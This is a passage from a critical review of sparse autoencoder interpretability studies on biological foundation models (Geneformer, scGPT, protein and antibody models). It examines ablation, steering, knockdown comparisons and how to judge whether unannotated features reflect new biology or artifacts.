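For example, ablating F1023, a feature for the microtubules that separate chromosomes in cell division, lowered the logits by an average of 2.799 at target positions and 0.367 elsewhere, a ratio of 7.6. The median ratio across the 50 features was 2.36, with 30 features above 2 and six above 10.

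A feature can have a high ratio even when ablating it has a small effect. F2035, a feature for the negative regulation of cell differentiation, had the highest ratio, 114.5. Ablating it changed the target logits by only 0.208, less than a tenth of the change for F1023, but the average change in other genes was almost zero (0.002). Positive and negative changes cancel in that average, which affects the ratio we should expect by chance. If ablation changed each gene's logit by a random amount centred on zero, the average over 1,980 other genes would be about ten times closer to zero than the average over 20 target genes, so the ratio would typically be about 10. If ablation shifted every gene's logit equally, the ratio would be 1. A researcher could find the right baseline by recalculating the ratio for random sets of genes.

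Those random sets should contain genes on which the feature is about as active as on its targets, because the test is partly circular. Kendiukhov annotated each feature from the genes on which it was most active. Ablation directly changes activations only where the feature was active, and the prediction at each position depends heavily on the activation there, so the effects will tend to fall on the annotated genes whatever the feature represents. The damaged-cell feature from the previous section, which is most active on 13 mitochondrial genes, would probably get a high specificity for oxidative phosphorylation.

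An unmatched feature has no annotated genes to serve as targets, so researchers can't calculate this ratio for it. They could still ablate the feature and list the genes whose predictions changed most, but they would already know that the feature was active on many of those genes.

### A null result caused by the test

Kendiukhov repeated the experiment on 50 features at layer 7 of scGPT and found almost no specificity. The median ratio was 0.98, the mean was 1.02, and no feature exceeded 2. Because he had not kept the cells' expression values when he extracted the activations, he gave every gene a placeholder value of 1.0. He suspects that this weakened the result, so it may not show that scGPT's features lack specific effects.

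That is plausible, because identical values erase most of the differences between cells, and the SAE had learned its features from activations computed with real values. A later study used real expression values and found that ablating scGPT's features had consistent effects on features in later layers. It did not repeat the specificity test, so the question remains open.

The SAE's reconstruction error could also push the ratio towards 1. At layer 7, the SAE misses about 14% of the variance in scGPT's activations. If a researcher compares the ablated model with the untouched one, the measured change includes this error at every position, whether or not the gene is a target. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), a study of text models, avoids this by comparing the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction.

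Steering can also fail for mundane reasons, such as a sign error. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test on a small artificial model in which the matched feature pointed opposite to the true one. The code always steered in the positive direction, which pushed the output into a range that the model cuts off at zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0. The effect appeared once the code accounted for the sign.

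### Redundant features

Ablation can also miss a feature that matters, because other features may carry the same information. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a text model, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. They instead steered features in both directions, but acknowledged that steering can push a model's activations outside their normal range.

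Biological models seem to have this redundancy too. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated related Geneformer features in groups. The effect of removing two at once was 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and for three it was 59%. Kendiukhov attributes this to several features carrying information about the same pathway. But the figure was just as low (56%) for the one group that combined two pathways, DNA damage and cell division, so part of the shortfall may come from a general limit on how much the model's output can change.

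Redundancy also makes negative results hard to interpret when larger parts of a model are removed. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found that removing attention heads thought to encode gene regulation did not degrade performance. Those heads may contain no useful information about regulation, or other parts of the model may contain the same information.

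The same exhaustive mapping also illustrates the opposite problem, a test that nearly every feature passes. Kendiukhov ablated all 4,065 features at layer 5 that were active often enough to test, and all but eight had a significant effect on at least one feature in a later layer. If those effects are real, showing that the model uses a feature barely helps to distinguish biology from artifacts. However, the mapping used only 20 cells and a cut-off of half a standard deviation. An effect of that size has a p-value of about 0.04 in an ordinary t-test on 20 cells, and there were more than 50 million possible pairs of features, so some of the links are probably noise.

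### Predicting a gene without controlling it

A feature can predict a property well without giving control over it. For example, Haque and colleagues steered three features for the antibody gene IGHJ4 in the last layer of p-IgGen, without reliable effect. Some features in earlier layers predicted the gene better, with an F1 of about 0.95. Haque and colleagues report that steering failed across all layers and for several genes, but they do not show those results.

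They suggest that the SAE had split the concept of a J gene into features for single residues, so raising one of them was not enough. Timing may also matter. When the model generates an antibody from start to end, a feature for the tyrosine unique to IGHJ4 activates only once that tyrosine is in the sequence, and by then the J gene is largely determined.

Ordered SAEs gave better control. Their dictionaries are nested, each forming the start of the next, so the earliest features have to represent broad properties. Raising one such feature steadily increased the share of IGHJ4 antibodies (correlation with steering strength 0.94), and raising another reduced it (−0.98). Steering with ordered features for IGHJ6 worked in the other two antibody models. However, p-IgGen's steerable features were active across much of the sequence, which makes them harder to interpret.

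The ordering may not be the only reason for the improvement. The Ordered SAEs had a quarter as many features per dimension, and Haque and colleagues selected p-IgGen's steerable features from the first 50. They also don't describe steering along random directions, which would show how easily the choice of J gene shifts.

A feature for a residue unique to IGHJ4 is a sensible detector of that gene, so the failed steering does not make the TopK features artifacts. Successful steering also does not identify a biological cause, because enzymes in a developing B cell select a J segment by cutting and rejoining the DNA, and no feature of p-IgGen corresponds to that process.

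*Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that raising and lowering a "viral defense" feature of AIDO.Cell changed gene expression in opposite directions, and that steering a combination of features moved CD4+ T cells towards a CD8+ profile. The shift towards CD8+ is not surprising, because the method had searched for features that would produce it. The experiment does not show which gene a biologist would have to change to convert a real cell.

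Kendiukhov steered 14 Geneformer features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. When he multiplied the three from the last layer by five, the predictions for every immature cell moved towards maturity, though only by 0.001 to 0.0025 in cosine similarity. Features in earlier layers mostly had mixed or opposite effects. He calls this causal evidence that a feature's layer determines the direction of the change. The last-layer result has a simpler explanation. Activations in that layer feed almost directly into the predictions, so strengthening a feature that is more active in mature cells should make the predictions look more like those for mature cells. If most of the mature cells had come from one laboratory, a feature for that laboratory would probably have had the same effect.

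### Comparison with real gene knockdowns

Testing whether features reflect causes in cells requires changing the cells. For his atlas, Kendiukhov used published data from CRISPRi, a technique that blocks transcription of a chosen gene. He took 100 knockdowns in K562 cells, 48 of which targeted transcription factors, with 20 cells per knockdown. He ran these cells through Geneformer and looked for layer 11 features whose activity differed from that in control cells.

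At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 knockdowns, with an average of 2.5 features changing per knockdown. For each transcription factor, Kendiukhov used Fisher's test to check whether the top genes of the changed features were enriched for the factor's known targets in the TRRUST database. This was true of only 3 of the 48 factors. The features evidently respond when a cell's expression changes, but seldom in a way that identifies the targets of the knocked-down factor.

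An SAE trained only on leukaemia cells might lack features for regulation that matters elsewhere, so Kendiukhov repeated the test with his control SAEs, whose training data also included immune, kidney and lung cells. At the best of four layers, 5 of the 48 factors passed, none of which were among the original three. Random sets of three and five factors drawn from the 48 would have no factor in common 71% of the time, so many of these passes may be due to chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation lies in Geneformer, not in the SAE's training data.

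The main objection, which he acknowledges, is that TRRUST lists only a fraction of the true targets. Suppose a factor has 100 targets among 20,000 genes, and ten of them are among a feature's top 20 genes. If the database lists 20 of the targets, there is a 90% chance that it includes at least one of those ten, and one is enough for a p-value of 0.02. If it lists only five, the chance falls to 42%, but about 20 of 48 such factors would still pass before any correction for multiple testing. Missing targets could therefore hide weak links between features and regulation, but if the features followed regulation as closely as in this example, missing targets alone would be unlikely to explain the result.

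### Tracing effects from feature to feature

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, used a better list of targets and many more comparisons. He ablated 120 Geneformer features in 200 K562 cells and measured the change $\Delta$ in the activity of each feature in later layers. The effect size is

$$d = \frac{\overline{\Delta}}{\sigma_\Delta}$$

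where $\sigma_\Delta$ is the standard deviation of the change across cells. He counted a pair of features as linked if $|d|$ exceeded 0.5 and more than 70% of the cells changed in the same direction. This gave 52,116 links. The measure rewards consistency and not size, so a feature that falls by a tiny 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has a $d$ of −2.

About 52% of the links between annotated features connected a pair that shared an annotation, compared with 8.5% after Kendiukhov shuffled the annotations. But he had chosen the 120 features for their rich annotations. With 20 features drawn at random from the annotated ones, the share fell to between 22% and 26%. That is still well above chance, so the model connects related features.

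Kendiukhov distinguishes these causes within the model from regulation in cells, and tested whether the former predict the latter. He paired the top genes of each ablated feature with the top genes of the features it affected, and used the sign of $d$ to predict whether knocking down one gene would raise or lower expression of the other. The predicted direction was correct for 52.08% of 785,087 pairs in K562.

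This looks slightly better than a coin toss, but about 85% of the predictions were decreases, and so were about 53% of the measured changes. Unrelated predictions would then agree with the measurements about

$$0.85 \times 0.53 + 0.15 \times 0.47 \approx 52\%$$

of the time. The exact baseline was 52.06%, so the links had essentially no predictive value. In RPE1, a non-cancerous cell line, the accuracy was 56.40% against a baseline of 56.05%.

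Knockdowns also affect many genes indirectly, so Kendiukhov looked separately at pairs supported by ChIP-seq, which records where transcription factors bind DNA. The advantage over the baseline rose to 0.89 percentage points in K562 and 1.03 in RPE1. He interprets this as a weak but detectable signal of direct regulation. But with 3,545 and 5,009 pairs, the standard errors are about 0.8 and 0.7 points even if all the pairs are independent, so neither result is clearly different from zero.

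The binding data lend some support to the objection about TRRUST. Known regulatory pairs were only 1.12 times as common as expected among the model's predictions when Kendiukhov used TRRUST, but 2.06 times as common when he used ChIP-seq. The ChIP-seq comparison has its own confound, because the background included all 22,076 genes in the binding data, many of which K562 cells barely express. Active genes tend to have more proteins bound near them, and a model that reads only detected genes will mostly predict links between active ones. Limiting the background to genes with similar expression would show how much of the enrichment remains.

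### Changing the cell or the molecule

An experiment can distinguish an artifact from biology only if the two explanations predict different results. Suppose a feature has an average activity of 0.8 in patients' T cells and 0.3 in controls. It may track a program that transcription factor X switches on in the disease, or the four-hour delay before the patients' samples were processed. To test this, a laboratory could collect fresh T cells from a patient and knock down X in half of them. It could then process part of each half immediately and the rest after four hours, using the same kit.

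| Treatment | Activity if the feature tracks X's program | Activity if it tracks the delay |
|---|---|---|
| X intact, no delay | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| X intact, four-hour delay | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| X knocked down, no delay | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| X knocked down, four-hour delay | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The unaltered half should receive a CRISPRi guide that targets no gene, so that both halves go through the same procedure. The researcher should also delete X from the model's input for every cell. Otherwise the feature might respond only to the lower count of X and not to the genes X controls. Several patients are necessary, for the reasons given in the previous section. If both the knockdown and the delay change the feature, X may control genes that respond to handling, in which case the feature would be partly biological and partly technical.

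A hypothesis about a protein feature can be tested on the protein itself. Suppose an unmatched feature is active on a few residues of an enzyme, and a researcher suspects that those residues bind zinc, but the feature might instead respond only to the enzyme's bacterial genus. Mutating the residues in the model's input would probably reduce the feature's activity under either explanation, so the researcher has to make the mutant proteins and measure their zinc binding. Mutations at conserved positions often damage a protein anyway, so the researcher should also mutate equally conserved residues where the feature is inactive. If the feature responds only to genus, mutations in the two groups should abolish binding about equally often. If five of six mutations at active residues abolish binding and only one of six at inactive residues does, the one-sided p-value for that difference is 0.04.

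## What an unmatched feature is evidence for

Unmatched features make up a large part of most atlases. In Kendiukhov's atlases, 48% of Geneformer's features (39,284 of 82,525) and 69% of scGPT's (16,932 of 24,527) match no gene set in the five databases. These totals include features from every layer of both models, so many of them may reflect the same phenomenon. Even so, if one in a hundred reflected unknown biology, more than 500 features would be worth investigating. Nobody knows the true share, which could be one in five or one in ten thousand.

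### How the rate depends on the labels

Protein models show how much the choice of labels can change the share of features that match one. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that predicts how proteins fold. Its developers compared the model's SAE features with 562 kinds of label for residues and 8,714 for whole proteins, and found that 13.7% of the features matched a label. The share was 21.3% for an SAE trained on ESM-C, the protein model that supplies RumiFold's input, and 1.1% for an untrained SAE. The developers call these scores lower bounds because they counted every missing Swiss-Prot annotation as a negative.

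Another SAE for ESM-C has no unmatched features, because in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a description for each of its 16,384 features. GPT-5 assigned 967 of them to compositional bias and 284 to repeats, so about 8% have a description that names a possible source of artifacts. A description is weak evidence of biology, since features of randomized text models also received accurate descriptions.

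In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) applied five methods to the same features of the smallest ESM-2. At layer 4, InterPro labels on individual residues covered 61% of the features. Adding whole-protein labels, sequence motifs, position in the chain and the local shape of the protein raised this to 93.5%.

| Model | Labels | Unmatched features |
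|---|---|---|
| Geneformer | Gene sets from five databases | 48% |
| scGPT | Gene sets from five databases | 69% |
| RumiFold | Swiss-Prot | 86% |
| ESM-C, in *RumiFold* | Swiss-Prot | 79% |
| ESM-2, layer 4 | InterPro, by residue | 39% |
| ESM-2, layer 4 | Any of five methods | 6.5% |
| ESM-C, in the enzyme study | Descriptions by GPT-5 | 0% |

### Kendiukhov's unmatched features

Kendiukhov examined whether the unmatched features in Geneformer are noise, using four of its 18 layers. He first grouped all the features at each layer into modules, meaning sets of features that tend to be active on the same tokens. For each pair of features, he computed the pointwise mutual information

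$$\text{PMI}(i,j) = \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is active and $P(i,j)$ is the share on which both are. Two unrelated features that are each active on 1% of tokens would coincide on 0.01%. If they coincide on 0.08%, their PMI is 3. A clustering algorithm then divided the network of strong links into modules.

Between 95% and 98.5% of the unmatched features shared a module with matched ones. This is weak evidence that they take part in the same biology, because each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together cover 96% to 99.5% of its features, so almost any feature would share a module with matched ones. By Kendiukhov's counts, unmatched features at the four layers are also more likely than matched ones to fall outside every module (2.8% compared with 0.4%).

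He also looked for groups of unmatched features with similar top genes, which would be a better sign of a shared unknown program. He had set a target of at least 10% of unmatched features in such groups and found 2% to 3%. In one group, the top genes were ribosomal protein genes, which is odd because KEGG has a ribosome gene set that those features could have matched. Ribosomal genes are also among those that shallow sequencing favours.

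Kendiukhov acknowledges three limits of the module analysis: shared membership may be nearly unavoidable, features may be active together for statistical reasons, and he did no perturbation experiments on these features. He concludes that most of them are probably not random noise, but that this doesn't show they are biologically meaningful. Some could represent batch effects, for example, which aren't random noise either.

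In his later mapping of layer 5, Kendiukhov found that 8 of the 20 features with the most effects on downstream layers had no annotation. He argues that researchers who study only annotated features will miss some of the most important parts of the model, a fair criticism of earlier work, including his own. But their influence doesn't make those eight features more likely to be biological, because a model could well rely heavily on a feature for sequencing depth. Their 40% share of the top 20 is also roughly what chance would give, since about 46% of all the features he traced at that layer lack an annotation.

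### Two meanings of "novel"

The atlas lists 82,336 Geneformer features as "novel" based on their geometry, regardless of what biologists already know. A feature is novel in that table if its direction has a cosine similarity of no more than 0.7 with any of the 50 main axes of variation at its layer, which Kendiukhov found by singular value decomposition. More than half of the novel features match a known gene set, so the total is not a count of potential discoveries, though a reader could easily take it for one. The methods section of the same paper makes this misreading easier by using "novel feature characterization" as the heading for its analysis of unannotated features.

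Only 189 features align with a main axis, and 27 of them (14.3%) match an annotation, compared with 52.5% of the rest. Their layers do not explain the gap, because most of them are in the early layers, where matches are common. If they matched as often as other features in the same layers, about 103 would have an annotation.

Technical variation could explain why a feature is unmatched, since the main axes in Schuster's simulation tracked the batch. Unmatched features in Geneformer might also reflect how many genes the laboratory detected in a cell, or a gene's place in the ranked list. Kendiukhov did not test these possibilities. A feature could also be unmatched without being a technical artifact, because one that is active on a broad mixture of genes may have no single pathway among its top 20.

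The features that persist through the model show a similar pattern. About 1.8% of the features at layer 0 have a close counterpart in several later layers, and only 3.7% of these match an annotation, compared with 59.6% of the shorter-lived ones. The persistent features might reflect a property of the input that every layer uses, such as a gene's rank. Kendiukhov has released the trained SAEs, so it would be easy to correlate both the 189 aligned features and the persistent ones with rank, gene count and batch.

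### From a passed test to a probability

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 unmatched features, of which 50 reflect new biology. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) A test passes 90% of those 50 and 20% of the other 950. Of the features that pass, the share that reflect new biology is

$$\frac{50 \times 0.9}{50 \times 0.9 + 950 \times 0.2} = \frac{45}{235} \approx 19\%$$

The test is reasonably good, but four out of five features that pass it are not real features, because real features were heavily outnumbered at the start. A second test with the same pass rates, if independent of the first, leaves an average of 40.5 real features and 38 others, which raises the share of real features to 52%.

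The result depends heavily on the starting share:

| New biology among 1,000 features | After one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 9% |
| 50 | 19% | 52% |
| 200 | 53% | 84% |

Testing for module membership barely changes the odds that a feature is real. If 99% of real features and 97% of the others passed, the share of real features would rise from 5.0% before the test to 5.1% among those that passed.

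A researcher can roughly estimate the test's pass rate for known biology by hiding the annotations of some matched features and running the test on them. Running it on features that clearly track batch or length gives a similar estimate for artifacts. Neither group is a perfect stand-in, since unknown biology may be rarer or subtler than the biology already in databases. The starting share is much harder to estimate, and none of the work discussed here attempts it.

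The other difficulty is that the two tests may not be independent. The second test helps only if the artifacts that passed the first are no more likely than other artifacts to pass again. Suppose the researcher first retrains the SAE to see whether a feature reappears, then ablates the feature to see whether the model's output changes. A batch feature will probably pass both tests, because batch accounts for a lot of the variance in those cells. If 80% of the artifacts that passed the first test also pass the second, 152 remain along with the 40.5 real features. Real features are then 21% of those that passed, hardly better than the 19% after one test.

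Tests that use the same cells or sequences are often related in this way, because they share the same batches, over-sampled species and contaminants. Changing the null control can help somewhat. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) screened 141 hypotheses and found that the same structure could look highly significant against one control and not significant against a stricter one. It recommends agreement between independently trained models as the strongest test. Such agreement would rule out quirks of a single model, but models with different architectures are often trained on overlapping public databases, so a feature they share may reflect a contaminant as easily as a binding site.

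### The case for optimism

Some unmatched features are probably discoveries, because databases are far from complete and some are very small. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that ELM, the main collection of short functional motifs in eukaryotic proteins, had only about 350 entries in 2025. Adding an entry is slow because biologists have to find several protein regions with the same function and align them. A protein model trained on millions of sequences could plausibly have learned motifs that nobody has catalogued.

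Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue more generally that SAEs are useful for finding concepts that researchers have not specified in advance. A classifier needs someone to specify the concept first, but an SAE produces a long list of candidates, from which a researcher can select those that predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs have done poorly when researchers already know what they are looking for. In one evaluation they cite, covering 113 text classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE features did no better than those built on the model's own activations. They include protein models among the promising applications and cite the work by Adams and colleagues on features that predict heat stability.

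*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* similarly reports that, in nanobodies (small antibody fragments), features associated with a high melting temperature were active on residues already known to matter, such as those in disulfide bonds, and also on residues that nobody had linked to stability. The latter are good candidates for an experiment, since a laboratory can change one residue and measure the melting temperature again.

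Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a narrower sense than a biologist might expect. They explain in a footnote that an unknown concept is one the researcher could not have named beforehand but may understand once it appears. For example, surprise is a familiar idea, even if nobody knew that it predicts clicks on headlines. Sequence length could be an unknown that an SAE discovers in the same sense. Peng and colleagues also recommend SAEs for finding the illegitimate features that medical models sometimes rely on. SAEs are useful for this because they pick up artifacts along with other features.

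A feature's unreliability matters less once a researcher has named the concept it seems to mark, because they can then label the data for that concept directly and ignore the feature. For example, if a feature seems to mark prolines in loops, the researcher can count prolines in loops and check whether the count predicts heat stability. This works less well for the most interesting unmatched features, which nobody can yet describe.

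### Geometry as a missing kind of label

Setlur and colleagues provide the best evidence that many unmatched features lack a label because databases omit a whole kind of property. They used 44 numbers to describe the shape and rough amino acid composition of the protein chain around each residue, covering how sharply the chain bends and twists, how flat it is and how many distant residues lie nearby. For each SAE feature, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active.

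Some of the results are impressive. Four features at layer 4 share one InterPro label, for an ATP-binding domain, but each is active on a different part of the domain. The geometric descriptions distinguish them. Another feature, f/8518, responds to a twisted arrangement of beta strands. The classifier trained on Swiss-Prot proteins also predicted the feature's activity in six families of metagenomic proteins, which come from DNA collected directly from the environment and often have no annotation.

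Most of the geometric matches are weak, though. Setlur and colleagues counted a feature as matched if the classifier beat a shuffled control, which is a lenient test. They measured match strength by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0.01 for guessing, because a typical feature is active on about 1% of residues. Between 82% and 95% of the geometric matches scored below 0.3. Only 4% to 17% of all features, depending on the layer, had a geometric match that scored above 0.3.

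The control may also make matches look more significant than they are. It shuffles each protein's active residues individually, which breaks up any run of neighbouring active residues. A feature with such runs can therefore match any property that changes slowly along the chain better than its shuffled version does. Position is one such property, and 62% to 79% of the features matched a position label, such as the first tenth of the protein. A stricter control would shift the pattern of activity along the chain and keep the runs intact.

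Geometric labels overlap with other labels, so at most 14% to 17% of the features at any layer can owe their annotation to geometry alone, based on each method's coverage. Most of the structures were AlphaFold predictions, which raises a concern about using one model to interpret another. Setlur and colleagues repeated the analysis on crystal structures of seven proteins and got nearly the same scores, which eases this concern somewhat.

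A feature that strongly matches a geometric property is unlikely to be an artifact, but it usually isn't a discovery either, because biologists have studied bends, helices and beta strands for decades. Comparing features with geometry therefore identifies many previously unmatched ones as known biology, and other kinds of labels may do the same for some of the rest.

### An order of checks

A laboratory that can afford to test ten candidate features can expect about five to reflect new biology if 52% of its candidates do, about two if 19% do, and perhaps one or none if 5% do. It therefore makes sense to run the cheap checks on every feature first and the expensive ones only on the few that pass.

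| Check | Main cost | What it can rule out | What may still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the feature with length, position, token boundaries, gene rank and total counts | Computation on stored activations | The feature only tracks the format or size of the input | Repeats, species, batch |
| Alter the sequence, or downsample the cell | More runs of the model | The feature needs only base composition, a repeat or a certain depth | Contaminants, over-sampled species, donors |
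| Compare it with species, donor, batch and the source of the records | Finding and cleaning the metadata | A recorded group of samples, or a contaminated record, explains the feature | Differences that nobody recorded |
| Repeat the analysis on data from another source | A second dataset | The feature depends on one laboratory, cohort or collection | Artifacts common to all sources |
| Change the cell or molecule in the laboratory | Months of work | The predicted biological effect does not exist | Effects with a different cause from the one proposed |

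*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) supports starting with computation. It notes that several useful null controls, such as shuffling labels or rotating the activations at random, need no retraining and take at most one run of the model. Searching more databases and trying other kinds of label, such as geometry, takes little more work. The first four checks can't rule out known biology that the original database omits, so a researcher should do this search before anyone orders reagents.

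Goodfire's work on Alzheimer's disease is an example of these checks. Pleiades, a model from the company Prima Mente, reads DNA together with its methylation, a chemical mark that affects gene activity. Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from fragments of DNA in the blood, using data from 81 people. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine SAE features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and that all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

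With most DNA data, that would be enough reason to set the features aside. Here length may be informative, because DNA in the blood tends to break between nucleosomes, the protein spools that cells wind it around, and the lengths partly reflect which cells died and how. A feature can therefore be useful even when it fails a check, because the failure replaces a vague hypothesis with a more specific one, in this case that Alzheimer's changes the lengths of DNA fragments. As Peng and colleagues recommend, Goodfire then dropped the SAE features and built a simple classifier from fragment lengths.

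Trimming one person's long fragments to the length of short ones in the model's input would show whether the nine features respond to length itself or to the sequences at the ends of short fragments.

A more serious question is whether patients' and controls' blood samples waited equally long before processing. If a sample waits, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA, which changes the mix of lengths. Patients and controls in the first cohort were similar in age and sex, but Goodfire does not report how long their samples waited. It did rank the measurements within each person, which would remove a uniform shift in length but might not remove one that affects some regions of the genome more than others.

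The new data came from 25 people in a separate cohort. The length classifier reached an AUROC of 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.95. A methylation classifier reached 0.55, but its interval ran from 0.29 to 0.79, so it is uncertain which classifier performs better. The result makes it less likely that a quirk of the first cohort explains the length classifier's performance. The test would not reveal a difference in sample handling that occurred in both cohorts, such as patients giving blood at a clinic and controls giving it elsewhere.

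Goodfire acknowledges that it cannot tell from its analysis whether fragment length tracks the disease or an artifact of data collection, and that finding out will take experiments. One experiment would be to draw blood from new patients and controls at the same place and process it immediately. If fragment length still differed between the two groups, processing delay could not explain the difference.

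Readers can rarely judge from published accounts how selective such a process was. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, found that most work on genome models uses a single interpretability method and reports only isolated successes. In their benchmark on transcription factor binding, different methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction. They propose standards modelled on clinical trials, which must report adverse events as well as benefits. For unmatched features, the equivalent would be to report how many entered each check and how many passed. One striking feature from a dictionary of 4,608 is much stronger evidence if the researchers examined ten features than if they examined all of them and picked the best.
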